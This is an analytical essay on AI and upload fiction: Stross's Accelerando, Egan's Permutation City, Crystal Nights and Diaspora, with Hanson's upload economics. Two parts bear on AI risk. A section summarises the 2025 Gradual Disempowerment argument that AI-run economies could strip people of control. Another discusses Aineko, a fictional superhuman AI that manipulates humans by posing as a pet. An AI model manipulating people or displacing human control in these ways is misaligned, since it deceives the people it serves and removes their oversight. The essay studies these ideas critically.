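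Anyone can refuse, but those who accept get richer and so decide what happens next. Marszalski connects this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that artificial evolution might leave no niche for human-like minds. Humour, love, games and art give human life much of its meaning, but competitors without them may be more successful economically.

People who stay as they are can't safely take part by hiring an Economics 2.0 agent or buying shares. The same leaflet lists activities that are legal on Saturn but stupid, including signing a financial contract with anything that runs Economics 2.0 and giving one's bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister. A client who doesn't understand what an agent is doing has no way to tell whether it is defrauding them.

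Economists also object that even the least productive trader gains from trade, because the more productive ones do best to specialise. This is true, but the gains may not cover the cost of staying alive. People need land, air and sunlight, and the narrator remarks that they make "notoriously poor use" of the silicon and rare elements beneath them. If a hillside is worth more as computers than its inhabitants could ever earn on it, they will keep it only while somebody enforces their ownership. The novel's news bulletins leave out what became of the courts and armies that used to do this, which is the largest gap in Stross's mechanism.

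Some scholars read the novel's economy as a portrait of finance. Stephens follows the critic Steven Shaviro, who called the singularity a fantasy of finance capital, and identifies Economics 2.0 with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Traders first used derivatives to insure against risk and now use them largely to speculate, which tends to make markets less stable. To most people they look like equations moving by themselves, although they rest on human debts and promises. Stephens finds the same illusion in the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* came out in the same year as *Accelerando*. Kurzweil promises a total break in human history, yet business models and intellectual property survive it, and he barely mentions politics. On this reading, Stross shows the economic forces that would drive Kurzweil's future, with computing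 power in place of profit.

The reading fits the passage about money and options very well, but it fits the allocation algorithms less well, because they abolish the market instead of abstracting from it, and Macx designed his system to annoy free-market economists. Stross seems to have thought that a perfected planned economy and a perfected market would have much the same effect on anyone too slow to take part.

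### The Vile Offspring

The people on Saturn call the new owners of the inner solar system the Vile Offspring. These are the latest generation of posthuman minds, whose ancestors include altered humans and AIs. They live in a Matrioshka brain, which consists of tiny computers orbiting the Sun in shells nested like Russian matryoshka dolls. The innermost shell runs on sunlight and gives off waste heat, the next shell out runs on that heat at a lower temperature, and so on until little useful energy remains. The computers are made of computronium, matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible, and the shells grow as long as there are planets left to convert.

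The Offspring are exploring every possible human experience from the inside. They take a well-documented historical person, work backwards from the person's writings to a mind that could have produced them, and fill in a genome from living relatives. They run the simulation and, when finished, transmit it to charities on Saturn, which supply a body. The leaflet tells these arrivals that their memories of dying are fabricated, that they have never been alive before, and that they cannot inherit their originals' property. According to the leaflet, nobody knows why the Offspring do this. Guesses include historical research, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery. Stross has since described the flood of copies as a denial-of-service attack on the surviving humans, who have to house them all.

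The Offspring intend to recycle Earth to fill a gap in their shells. The unfinished brain already dims the sky, and plants are dying for lack of light. The narrator compares people to tapeworms, which have about a thousand neurons and cannot follow their host's conversation. The host's immune system attacks them anyway, without the host thinking about them. Earlier generations of posthumans were openly hostile, and at one point the narrator expects a war, but the story would end the same way without either, because the Offspring want people's home planet as building material and their construction blocks the light that crops need.

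### Stross's arithmetic

The bulletins give the computing power of the solar system in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Many online copies have lost the superscripts, so the mass of the planets appears as "2 x 1027 kilograms" instead of 2 × 10²⁷. The true figure is about 2.7 × 10²⁷, most of it Jupiter. With the exponents restored, the numbers are these:

| Time in the novel | Stross's figure | What follows from it |
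|---|---|---|
| 2010s | 45,000 babies a day add 10²³ MIPS | 2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS per brain |
| 2010s | 30 million processors a day add 10²³ MIPS | 3 × 10¹⁵ MIPS per processor |
| 2020s | a threshold of 1 MIPS per gram | 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS in total |
| 2030s | people supply 10²⁸ MIPS, machines 10³³ | about 500 MIPS per gram |
| 2040s | 1,000 MIPS per gram | 2 × 10³³ MIPS in total |
| About 2050 | 10⁴² MIPS | a billion times the 2030s total |

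The figures are consistent enough to show that the restored exponents are right. Nine billion people sharing 10²⁸ MIPS have about 10¹⁸ each, close to the value for a newborn. The narrator says that 10⁴² MIPS could support a billion civilisations like the one before the planets were dismantled, and a billion times 10³³ is 10⁴².

In the 2030s, the machines double every 20 million seconds, or about seven and a half months. Growth from 10³³ to 10⁴² MIPS is a billionfold increase, which takes about 30 doublings, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Thirty doublings take 600 million seconds, or 19 years, which roughly fits the novel's calendar.

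The doubling time may also come from combining two growth rates. In the third chapter, the number of processors doubles every 14 months. If the power of each one also doubles every 18 months, as in a popular version of Moore's law, the total doubles every 7.9 months, or about 21 million seconds. Starting from the second chapter's 10²³ MIPS a day, production growing at that rate adds up to more than 10³⁰ MIPS in ten years. That is close to the threshold and about when the narrator expects it, which suggests that Stross did some calculations.

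A few of the novel's figures are inconsistent. The machines of the 2030s number a thousand trillion, each a tenth as powerful as a brain, which gives a total of 10³² MIPS, not the stated 10³³. In the 2040s, growth stalls at a "glass ceiling" until someone dismantles the larger planets, so the remaining 29 doublings have to fit into about a decade, at four months each.

Some of the inputs are also implausible. More than 350,000 babies are born each day, about eight times as many as in the novel. Stross's figure for the processing power of a human brain is twenty billion times higher than the roboticist Hans Moravec's best-known estimate, which is about 100 million MIPS. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec rates a 1,000-MIPS computer as reptile-scale.

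Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each instruction erases a single bit, the machines of the 2030s, most of them on Earth, would give off about sixteen times as much heat as the planet receives in sunlight. The later 10⁴² MIPS would need the power output of more than seven Suns. The computers in the novel glow dull red, and at that temperature the requirement rises to over twenty. In theory, circuits that erase almost nothing could avoid the limit. A simpler fix is to divide every figure by twenty billion, which removes the heat problem without affecting the plot, because the plot depends only on how much the machines think compared with people. The processors of the 2010s would then run at about 150,000 MIPS, a speed that a fast desktop chip of that decade could reach.

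The dismantling of the planets is more plausible than one might expect. According to *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, the Sun gives off enough energy in a matter of days to pull a rocky planet apart, and machines that build more machines could finish a shell around the Sun in about 40 years. The same calculation for Jupiter gives about 170 years, and Stross's narrator allows centuries. All this requires machines that can mine material and copy themselves unaided. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)* quotes Stross as saying, when the book came out, that he took mature nanotechnology as a given by the late 21st century. In the novel it is dismantling Mercury in the 2040s, decades ahead of his forecast.

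The threshold of 1 MIPS per gram has no evident meaning. The average includes all of Jupiter, which is nearly all gas that computes nothing, and the book doesn't explain why minds should change when the average reaches one. Chalmers's complaint that forecasters look at hardware when software is the bottleneck applies here. Even if the arithmetic correctly predicts when there would be enough hardware for superhuman minds, people might not know how to make one.

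### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), published twenty years after the novel, Kulveit, Douglas and other AI researchers argue that people could lose control of their future in a similar way, even if the planets are never dismantled. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, laws and purchases, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people. Companies need workers, and cultures need people to pass them on. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so a government that ruins its population also loses its income.

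If AI can do all of this work more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first grows weaker. People without wages have less to spend, and a state that doesn't need its citizens has less cause to listen to them. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial example, since their rulers rely less on taxes and often answer less to the public. The losses also reinforce each other, because companies that have done without people can use their wealth to change laws and opinions. Each step looks reasonable to whoever takes it, since a firm or country that keeps people in charge falls behind one that doesn't. The argument doesn't require any AI to plot against people, or any sudden jump in ability. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly of human life.

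Vittoria would have recognised most of this. But Stross's companies are conscious and hungry, whereas the firms in the 2025 paper can be ordinary ones following ordinary incentives. Stross also lets people join the new economy if they give up their minds, and his later chapters are interesting mostly for who accepts. In the paper, people stay as they are and lose control. *Accelerando* is almost entirely about economics, while the paper gives as much attention to the state and to culture. This helps explain why the law stops protecting human property, a question Stross passes over.

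Critics reply that the argument underrates AI systems that do what their owners want. An owner could ask such a system whether a policy will leave people powerless and how to prevent that. People could also live on shares, pensions or public money, as many already do. Defenders of the paper answer that whoever acts on such advice will lose out to competitors, and that a shareholder's income is only as safe as the state that upholds it. Much depends on how fierce the competition is. A government with no serious rivals could afford to support its people indefinitely out of a small part of a huge economy. In *Accelerando*, a thousand intelligent species crowd around one star with no authority over them, which is close to the worst situation for maintaining that support.

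### Does anyone survive?

A 2025 LessWrong essay, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, uses the novel as a scenario for a slow takeoff, with many competing AIs and a balance of power between them. The essayist had noticed that people who expect such a takeoff usually picture only its early years. Stross's novel also covers the later ones, so the essay strings together his bulletins from all nine chapters, which end with people living around a brown dwarf, a dim failed star, after the loss of Earth. The essayist considers the book about as optimistic as a story about a world of competing AIs could coherently be, and doubts that people would come out of it so well, since a single power that wanted all the matter within reach would be enough to destroy them.

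Stross gives a reason why no such power comes after them. A mind spread around a star depends on fast connections, and anything that moves away loses them. Amber's crew learn that the galaxy is littered with Matrioshka brains that stayed around their own stars and ran down. A commenter on the essay gave an economic version of the argument, that a probe to another star never pays because the economy that sent it will have changed a billion times before it arrives. The commenter rejected this argument because even very short-sighted traders could price a distant star through a chain of contracts, each depending on another that falls due slightly later. The essayist added that somebody would surely rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one. Both objections are sound, because one exception among trillions of minds would be enough. The essayist also points out that Stross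 says little about life once all matter has an owner and minds keep multiplying. Incomes might then fall to subsistence, a problem that Egan's Copies also face.

Stross then wrote in the comments that the book is much less optimistic than that. He said its narrator is Aineko, the robot cat that Macx owns in the first chapter. Aineko is a superhuman AI that has found people easier to manipulate when it looks like a pet. The survivors in the last chapter are simulations that it runs for reasons of its own. Stross, who posts on Hacker News as cstross, wrote more bluntly on 16 May 2026 that "by the end of the book our entire species is extinct". He added that all that remains is simulations or memories in something that is arguably not alive.

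The text supports him on Aineko. As early as the second story, Macx senses that some outside influence has pried him and his wife apart, and the cat watches his nightmares without caring. By the eighth chapter, Aineko runs the city on Saturn. The bulletins don't sound human either. They address the reader as "human" and later as "little tapeworm", and the last one describes people as an "infestation" whose members last two to three billion seconds (roughly 63 to 95 years) before they decay.

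The text gives less support to Stross's claim about extinction. He told LessWrong that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, but that chapter's bulletin counts six billion people, or sixty billion with copies and simulations, and most of those with bodies still live on Earth. In the last bulletin, people build colonies and trade through wormholes, and their grandparents would mostly recognise them. The bulletin never describes any of this as a simulation. A reader who has identified the narrator may suspect that it is one, particularly after the chapter about resimulated people, who need a leaflet to find out what they are. But the text also allows the colonies to be real. Stross's comments are good evidence of what he intended, though he wrote them more than twenty years after the stories and got the date of "Lobsters" wrong in one of them.

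Some other readers on Hacker News weren't persuaded. One argued that if Stross had meant a dystopia, he should have made the simulated people imperfect or degraded, because otherwise simulation removes whole classes of human problems. Another found the book optimistic because anything resembling humanity survives at all. A third had loved its futurism when young but realised on rereading it 15 or 20 years later that it was a tragedy. The essayist, who had doubted from the start that people could survive what the book describes, was already rereading it when Stross commented and promised to keep Aineko in mind for the rest.

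## Egan's Permutation City: copied minds and the dust theory

In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), Paul Durham wakes up in his own bed and realises within minutes that he is a simulation. Greg Egan, an Australian writer, expanded the novel from his earlier story "Dust". In it he explores what a mind in a computer consists of, and has little to say about minds cleverer than people. Durham comes to believe that a simulated mind may not need a computer.

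### The life of a Copy

In the novel, Copies, Egan's term for uploaded people, develop from medical computer models. Surgeons rehearse operations on models of the body, and later fit the models to individual patients. By 2020, scanners can map single neurons and measure the connections between them in a living brain. In 2024 a Boston neurosurgeon, John Vines, lets a complete model of himself wake up and talk. It tells him, "This is like being buried alive," and asks him to stop the simulation. He does, but then repeats the same run several times, reasoning that an identical simulation can't cause further distress.

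A Copy has no atoms or molecules. Its liver is a program that reproduces a liver's behaviour without simulating the underlying physics. The software models the body in fine detail, the brain cells in the finest, and the surroundings much more crudely. It traces light rays backwards from the Copy's eyes and computes only what the Copy is looking at, so a painting by Bosch is reduced to one grey rectangle when the Copy turns away.

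Even with these shortcuts, a Copy's brain runs seventeen times slower than a living one, because nobody can build faster hardware. A Copy experiences about seven months for every ten years that pass outside. Relatives who want to visit must slow their minds to match, so an afternoon with a dead great-grandfather takes half a week.

Copies without money run slower than that. Thomas Riemann, a dead Frankfurt businessman, owns his hardware through a foundation and runs at the full speed. Peer, who lives in what he calls the slums, buys time on an exchange where the price of computing has risen for fifteen years. At best he runs about thirty times slower than a living person, and at one point he runs sixty-seven times slower. One day a project to steer typhoons buys all the computing power on the market, and no machine runs Peer for more than ten hours. He doesn't notice until he sees it on a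 graph. Since a Copy can't feel a pause, Peer says one computation a year would suit him. His friend Kate replies that Copies are in more danger the less the outside world has to do with them.

In Egan's prologue, 98 percent of Copies come from people who are very old or dying, and 15 percent of these shut themselves down, usually within hours. Every Copy of a young, healthy person has done so. A healthy person who wakes as a Copy has lost his home, partner and body to the original. Shutting down feels to him like forgetting a dream because the original will carry on, whereas a Copy of a dead person has no surviving original.

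Durham's first four Copies all quit within fifteen minutes of subjective time, so he disables the option to quit before he wakes the fifth. When the fifth Copy tries to leave by pulling the release on a simulated parachute, he finds a polite note from Durham inside. The Copy is sure he could never have done this to anyone else. Durham could do it to his own Copy because he thought of it as self-control, and because he no longer shared the Copy's future.

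Others refuse the scan. Francesca, who is dying of cancer, tells her daughter Maria that Copies are intelligent, but that whether a Copy would be the same person as her is "a question of semantics, not a question of truth". Her own sense of who she is doesn't include a Copy. Maria answers that a woman of twenty might as well kill herself because she can't picture being fifty. This comparison assumes that a Copy is the same person at a later time, which is the point in dispute. Unlike a woman and her older self, a Copy and its original can exist at the same time, as Durham and his Copy do when they argue through a screen.

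Copies can also change what they feel and want. Thomas adjusts his mood by drinking from two decanters, Confidence and Optimism, because he finds a panel of sliders too blatant. Peer has a supervisory program that can adjust any part of his brain, and he uses it to remove his desire for food, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery. He then climbs down an endless skyscraper in perfect happiness. He has been descending for seven minutes, but planted memories make the descent seem to have had no beginning.

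*Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) follows Peer to the end of the book, where he gives himself new interests at random and decides that no single person lies behind all the changes. Someone who can edit his desires has nothing fixed to guide his edits. When Kate asks Peer to run a second version of himself in a city that Durham is building, he selects a state of mind labelled "clarity" before agreeing, and that choice has probably already settled his answer. Egan returned to the problem in *Diaspora*, his next novel about software people.

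### Durham's experiments

Durham wants to use his Copy in a series of tests. In each one, the Copy counts to ten while Durham changes how the computer produces the Copy's successive brain states. A second, identical Copy runs normally as a control, and neither Copy knows which one he is.

The first experiment varies how often the program completes a full description of the Copy. Normally it does so every thousandth of a second of the Copy's time. Durham lengthens the gap in steps to ten seconds, so the Copy's whole count falls between two descriptions. The Copy still hears himself say every number. He feels giddy, but puts this down to nerves.

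In the second experiment, the gap between states goes back to a thousandth of a second, so the count consists of ten thousand states. Durham changes the order in which the computer produces them. It runs them backwards, then with the odd states before the even ones, then in ten passes of every tenth state, and finally in random order. The Copy counts from one to ten as usual. Durham then starts negotiating for computers in different places so he can scatter the states in space as well as in time.

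The experiments could not have come out differently, because the Copy's report depends on the final state of his brain, which is the same however the computer reaches it. He would say that he had felt nothing odd even if he had felt nothing at all in between. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of questions and answers he put online in 2007, Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing. He calls it arguably irrational of Durham to run them, though not absurd for a man obsessed with these ideas.

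Another objection, made in the online essay *Dust*, is that the backwards run is impossible because the Copy's last state includes his memories of counting, and a computer can't produce those memories without first working through the counting. Egan concedes that skipping ahead is "almost certainly" impossible. He used it because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea. He suggests a version that would work, in which the computer could calculate all the intermediate states in some obscure code and use the ordinary code only for the later state that Durham wants first. A reader told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can skip enormous numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, but Egan doubts that it would speed up a simulation of anything like a human body.

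### From scrambled states to dust

The Copy draws a large conclusion from his count to ten. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Copy who runs in the usual way has experiences.
2. His experiences stay the same if the computer produces his states in a different order, in different places or in a different code.
3. In a scrambled run, cause and effect inside the computer don't follow the order of the experience. So cause and effect are no part of what makes the experience, and the pattern of states is enough.
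4. If the pattern is enough, the states could arise by chance, with no computer to produce them.
5. The universe contains so many scattered events that, given a free choice of which to link and how to read them, every pattern is in there somewhere.
6. So every ordering of this "dust" that contains an observer is experienced by that observer, whose world is as real as ours.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. In Durham's runs, the computer still derives every state from the Copy's starting state, using the rules for how neurons behave. Scrambling changes when the results appear, but not what they depend on. If the Copy had started out determined to stop at five, all the later states would have been different. The Copy imagines a faulty machine that twitches at random for a thousand years, and wonders if the machine might be conscious. It might happen to pass through the states of a man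 counting to ten, but it would have twitched the same way whatever the man had intended. A reader can therefore accept the first two steps and reject the third, by arguing that the order of the states doesn't matter but their dependence on one another does.

Egan replies to such objections that, on the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlation between states. Philosophers have defended similar views since David Hume, but they usually mean regularities across many cases, such as every struck match lighting. The dust theory relies on a pattern selected to fit a single case, which makes Egan's reply weaker than it looks. He can still fairly say that he has "yet to hear a convincing refutation" on purely logical grounds.

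*Dust* raises an objection to step 5. If the order of events could be redefined freely enough, two marks, a zero and a one, would be enough to represent the whole universe. A rule for reading the zero, then the one, then the one again, and so on, could spell out anyone's life. All the information would then be in the rule, and finding the rule would take as much computing as running the Copy. The Copy worries that the theory resembles the claim that a warehouse full of paint and canvas contains the complete works of Rembrandt.

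A believer could answer that nobody has to find the rule, because an ordering exists whether or not anyone writes it down. But in that case the dust contributes nothing, and every mind that mathematics can describe exists without any matter. The physicist Max Tegmark has defended a similar view, that every mathematical structure exists and our universe is one of them. Egan points his readers to Moravec's essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, whose ideas he considers essentially identical to the dust theory.

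Egan himself raised the best objection to the dust theory. An observer needs an orderly brain but not an orderly world around it. If every arrangement that contained an observer were real, those with chaos around the observer would vastly outnumber those with uniform laws. Suppose the surroundings came down to thirty yes-or-no facts and only one combination was lawful. The lawless combinations would outnumber it by about a billion to one, and real surroundings involve far more than thirty facts. Yet the world is orderly as far as anyone has looked, which Egan takes as strong evidence against the theory. Because there are infinitely many arrangements, a believer could try to rescue the theory by giving simple worlds more weight than chaotic ones. But nothing in the theory justifies that weighting, and Tegmark's view faces the same difficulty.

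### A universe without a computer

Durham acts on the theory by selling rich Copies places in a universe that can never be switched off, for two million ecus (a European currency) each. The universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own and its neighbours' present states. As Farnell describes it, the grid builds more of itself forever, so its inhabitants never run short of computing power. No machine on Earth could run it for long, but Durham only needs to start it, because according to the theory it should continue in the dust after he stops.

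He also wants the launch to prove that he is sane. He remembers being a Copy many times, but after each shutdown he woke to find some other explanation for these memories, such as mental illness. So he starts the grid in a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state that no earlier state could have produced. He reasons that if he later finds himself inside the grid and can trace its history back to that state, no other history will fit.

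In 2009 the mathematician Yair Glasner wrote to Egan to say that this doesn't work. A theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill shows that a cellular automaton has Garden-of-Eden states only if some of its states have more than one possible past. Suppose an automaton has four states, A, B, C and D, and each leads to exactly one next state. If none of them leads to A, all four must lead to the remaining three, so at least two lead to the same state. Anyone in that state can't tell which state came before it. The theorem covers infinite grids, where this counting argument isn't enough, but the result is the same. Egan added Glasner's point to his answers. Durham might land in a history where each state has only one possible past, but he can't count on it.

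### The Autoverse

The new universe has room for a second simulation, the Autoverse, which is a toy world with its own physics. Each cell holds a whole number from 0 to 255, which changes by simple arithmetic. Patterns of cells behave as thirty-two kinds of atom, and the atoms form molecules, from which the Autoverse's inventor built a bacterium. Its enthusiasts value it because everything in it follows from its lowest-level rules, whereas a Copy is a patchwork of shortcuts.

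Maria Deluca, an unemployed programmer, spends her savings on the Autoverse. For sixteen years people have tried to make its simulated bacteria evolve, and strain after strain has died out. Maria feeds hers a sugar with one small cluster of atoms out of place, which clogs their digestion, but one colony survives. She expected it to evolve an enzyme that would turn the altered sugar back into the original. Instead, the enzyme that splits the sugar has changed shape to fit the altered kind, and the bacteria now starve on their original food. Durham reads her report and hires her to design the seed of a living planet.

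Inside Durham's universe, the planet eventually produces the Lambertians, insect-like creatures that think in swarms. The Copies visit them to announce that they are their creators. The Lambertians reject the idea and find an explanation of their world that doesn't require anyone outside it. In this universe a better explanation physically overrides a worse one, so the Copies' world begins to fall apart. Farnell says that the Copies have been "out explained". The Lambertians aren't hostile and don't know they are doing any harm.

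Farnell reads this as a victory of artificial life, which grows from simple rules, over artificial intelligence, which programmers design from the top down. He compares the Copies to top-down AI. The comparison suits their bodies and rooms, but their brains were copied neuron by neuron from living people rather than designed. Egan's explanation is more modest. The ending contradicts the dust theory, in which the Copies' world should last forever, and he wrote it to express his sense that some deeper principle must keep the real universe so coherent, though he has never managed to say what that principle is.

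### Regret and "Crystal Nights"

Egan regrets the evolution of the Lambertians more than anything else in the novel. Some years after publication, he realised that getting from microbes to intelligent life in this way would mean billions of sentient creatures living, struggling and dying. In his view, anyone who did it on purpose would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". He thought people might soon try to breed AI by this method, and that the resulting AI would have every right to despise its makers.

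In Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), a billionaire, Daniel Cliff, has the idea. He made his fortune from a social network for children under three, and he owns the fastest processor in the world, which he keeps secret. In a round-up of reviews in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), Karen Burnham remarks that computer geniuses don't usually get rich by keeping things to themselves. Cliff does eventually license the process when he needs money.

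Cliff tries to hire Julie Dehghani, the AI researcher he most admires. She tells him AI is a maze and speed alone won't get anyone through it. She is appalled when he proposes using the speed for evolution. He asks if she isn't grateful to exist, given what her ancestors went through. She says nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and people could not have come into being any other way. He says someone worse will do it if he doesn't. She asks how his project would stop the other person's, and he replies that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. He also expects to select for gratitude, but she warns him that superhuman ability and doglike devotion may not go together.

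Cliff goes ahead without her. His creatures are crablike and live in a simulated world called Sapphire. He erases ten million of them at once to leave room for two promising groups. When progress towards language stalls, he blights their crops, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. He tells himself that their suffering is shallow. Then the translation software shows that the creatures are discussing grief, and he makes them all immortal that night.

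His change of heart is sincere, but his method ensures that it comes too late. A breeder who wants conscious minds must select among creatures that are nearly or already conscious, and he finds out which only afterwards. Cliff loses control for a related reason. He encourages the creatures to improve their own brains, and within a few hours of his time they are speaking a language his software can't translate. He has to recruit one of them, Primo, as an interpreter. When Primo asks why he didn't wait for a better computer or leave the work to his grandchildren, Cliff says he had no choice.

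### Hanson's economy of uploads

Most of the Copies in *Permutation City* are rich retirees who pay to exist. In *If Uploads Come First*, published the same year as the novel in the Extropians' magazine *Extropy*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what would happen if uploaded minds had jobs. He thanks Vinge for comments, and the only fiction in his reference list is Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man*. Nothing in the paper suggests that he had read Egan.

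Hanson assumes that designing an AI is harder than copying a brain, so uploads arrive while human skill is still worth paying for. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more copies of her should exist. She agrees to another copy if its life would be worth living, so its wages must cover its costs and some minimum comfort. The copy needs no childhood or training, and it can borrow the money to buy its own hardware.

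Suppose clients spend a total of $100,000 an hour on contract lawyers, shared among 1,000 lawyers. Running a copy costs $10 an hour, including its loan, and she wants at least $2 more for the copy itself.

| Lawyers | Hourly wage | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $90 |
| 2,000 | $50 | $40 |
| 5,000 | $20 | $10 |
| 8,333 | $12 | $2 |

She goes on making copies until the wage reaches $12. A human lawyer who needs $30 an hour to live on has to leave the profession once there are about 3,300 lawyers. If another upload is content with 50 cents, the wage falls to $10.50 and the first one's copies can't earn their minimum either. A few willing uploads can fill the whole profession, even if most refuse to take part. Hanson expects that within a few rounds of copying, most uploads will descend from the handful who valued life even when it was hard and who didn't much mind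 a copy being shut down.

The example also explains why Hanson's world differs from Egan's. If running a copy cost $150 an hour, nobody would make one to earn $100 an hour, and only people with savings would become copies. Egan's computing is scarce and getting more expensive, and his Copies take seventeen hours to do an hour's work. Hanson's is so cheap that he describes uploads seven millimetres tall who move 260 times faster than people. At some price between the two, a copy earns more than it costs to run, and the population changes from a small group living on savings to a rapidly growing workforce.

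Both writers expect a backlash. Durham warns Thomas that governments will outlaw Copies and confiscate their assets once weather control and Copies compete for the same processors. Hanson thinks a ban would only move the work to another country, and that delay would make the change more sudden because hardware would keep improving. He prefers to tax uploads and pay the losers. Total wealth rises in his scenario, so people who own enough shares could stop working and still get richer, though he admits that many won't own enough.

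Hanson developed the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, which Slate Star Codex reviewed when it came out (*Book Review*, 2016). "Em" is his term for an emulated brain, and Gizmodo interviewed him about ems while he was writing the book, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The main objection is to the premise that ems will arrive before other AI reaches human level. In a talk about the book, Hanson said experienced AI researchers typically told him that their field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. But within ten years of the book's publication, AI systems were doing a large amount of skilled office work, and nobody has yet uploaded a person.

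The wage argument also applies to AI, or to any other worker that is cheap to copy. An AI that could do the contract lawyer's job would work without the extra $2, so the price would settle at $10. Hanson's predictions about uploads' values are less useful for AI, because they start from human beings with human attachments to life. In 1994 he advised holding shares and property instead of relying on wages, and in a footnote he gave the same advice to anyone who expects AI to arrive before uploads.

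## Egan's Diaspora: software citizens and the limits of intelligence

In *Permutation City*, every healthy young person who wakes up as a Copy shuts down. *Diaspora*, published three years later, opens in 2975, when a civilisation has lived inside computers for nine hundred years and takes this for granted. Egan told Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that a violent event in space ravages the people who still have biological bodies and sends the survivors looking for an explanation and a refuge. In a 1998 interview he said he had wanted to make being software seem ordinary, and having a body seem strange and limiting.

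Most people live in polises, computers that each house a society of conscious programs, called citizens, and the simulated places where they meet. Konishi, the polis where the story begins, lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra and has backups across the solar system. The founding generations moved in during the Introdus, a mass upload in the late twenty-first century, in which nanomachines took people's bodies apart while recording them. The gleisners are also conscious software, but they run in robot bodies, mostly in space, because they want to stay in touch with the physical world.

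The biological people, whom the others call fleshers, remain on Earth. Some have kept the old human form, but others have altered their genes so heavily that separate groups can no longer understand each other. The bridgers, a community in Atlanta, are trying to restore communication by altering their own members in small steps, so that each can talk to neighbours on both sides.

Citizens think much faster than fleshers. A young citizen in the first chapter equates ten thousand teratau with 300,000 years, so a tau, the polis unit of time, lasts about a thousandth of a second. When a newborn citizen looks through a live camera at a pride of lions, the lions seem frozen.

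### A mind grown from a seed

The first chapter, which also appeared in a magazine as *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), follows the making of a citizen named Yatima. The conceptory, an unconscious program, normally makes children for parents who want them. About once every thirty years it makes an orphan, partly to test untried designs.

A Konishi mind starts as a seed, a string of a billion fields that each hold one of 64 instructions. The numbers evidently come from biology. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which cells read in groups of three when they make proteins, and 64 such groups are possible. The conceptory sorts the fields by what it knows about them:

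- Infrastructure fields have only one instruction that works. They build the basic design that all citizens share.
- Trait fields have several safe alternatives, which affect temperament, taste or small details of wiring.
- Indeterminate fields have only ever held one instruction, so nobody knows what the others would do.

For an orphan, the conceptory chooses the traits at random, then picks a thousand indeterminate fields and randomises those too. The only reliable way to predict what an altered seed will do is to carry out every step of its growth, which amounts to creating the mind.

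The seed grows much as an embryo does. Its first instructions fill an empty block of memory with forty overlapping waves of numbers, producing an irregular landscape. Identical copies of the seed then spread across it. Each copy reads the landscape around it and jumps to a different part of its instructions, so different regions develop differently. Egan compares this to an insect pupa, where the dose of a protein determines whether cells build a head, a thorax or an abdomen. Some copies then send out meaningless pulses, while other subprograms keep the junctions where enough pulses arrive together and dismantle the rest. Real brains do something similar before birth, when spontaneous activity in the eye helps wire the visual system.

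The orphan, a still unfinished mind, begins to perceive by sending random requests to the polis library until one returns a picture of a lion, along with the word. It requests the same picture repeatedly until it stops reacting, then settles into a balance between looking for novelty and looking for patterns. Ten thousand small detectors form, each responding to one thing, and they begin to connect, so that detecting a lion makes the antelope detector more sensitive. The links grow into symbols that can trigger each other when no lion is present. These symbols compete for the speech channel. The channel's output feeds back into the mind's input, so the orphan hears the winners: "Lion chasing antelope."

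Egan calls the mass of competing symbols a "pandemonium". The AI pioneer Oliver Selfridge used the word in the 1950s for a recognition system of competing "demons", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took it up in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) to argue that no central self in the brain chooses our words. The orphan also has a "universal grammar", the linguist Noam Chomsky's term for an inborn framework that children adjust to the language around them. At this stage the orphan is about eight minutes old by outside clocks and knows ten thousand words, but it does not know that it exists.

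The orphan learns about itself when three other citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, teach it a naming game in a public square. One of them points at the orphan, which looks behind itself and finds nothing. Then it moves its viewpoint back and sees its own body, which it takes for a fourth citizen whose movements it can somehow predict. It builds a model of this citizen's aims and uses a copy to explain Inoshiro's actions. The copy keeps predicting that Inoshiro will do what the orphan wants. After enough failures, it stops relying on the orphan's own plans and starts to match what Inoshiro does. Some psychologists think people understand each other in roughly this way, by using their own minds as a model and correcting for the differences.

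Later the orphan flies in front of an asteroid to show a crowd where it is heading, and discovers that the crowd already knew. The orphan can now hold beliefs about other people's beliefs, and be wrong about them. Its model of what the fourth citizen believes duplicates everything the orphan knows. The network discards the duplicate and connects the model to the mind itself, and Yatima says, "I know what I'm thinking." This step resembles Douglas Hofstadter's account in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where the self is one more symbol that a brain builds, one that represents the brain itself.

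The chapter is a convincing sketch of how self-knowledge could arise from parts that have none. It doesn't settle when experience begins, since the orphan is bored and frustrated well before it is self-aware. Konishi gives orphans control of their own minds only once they are self-aware. On its 5,023rd check, the conceptory finds that Yatima meets every criterion and makes that control permanent. Until then, it was ready to end the orphan at the first sign of damage, even after the orphan had learned to talk and made friends. The treatment of orphans raises, on a much smaller scale, the worry that made Egan regret the Lambertians.

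After that moment, nobody may alter a citizen without consent, even to cure insanity, so a citizen too damaged to ask for help could suffer for teratau. If a tau feels like about a second, as the pace of the conversations suggests, one teratau is more than thirty thousand years.

### Outlooks

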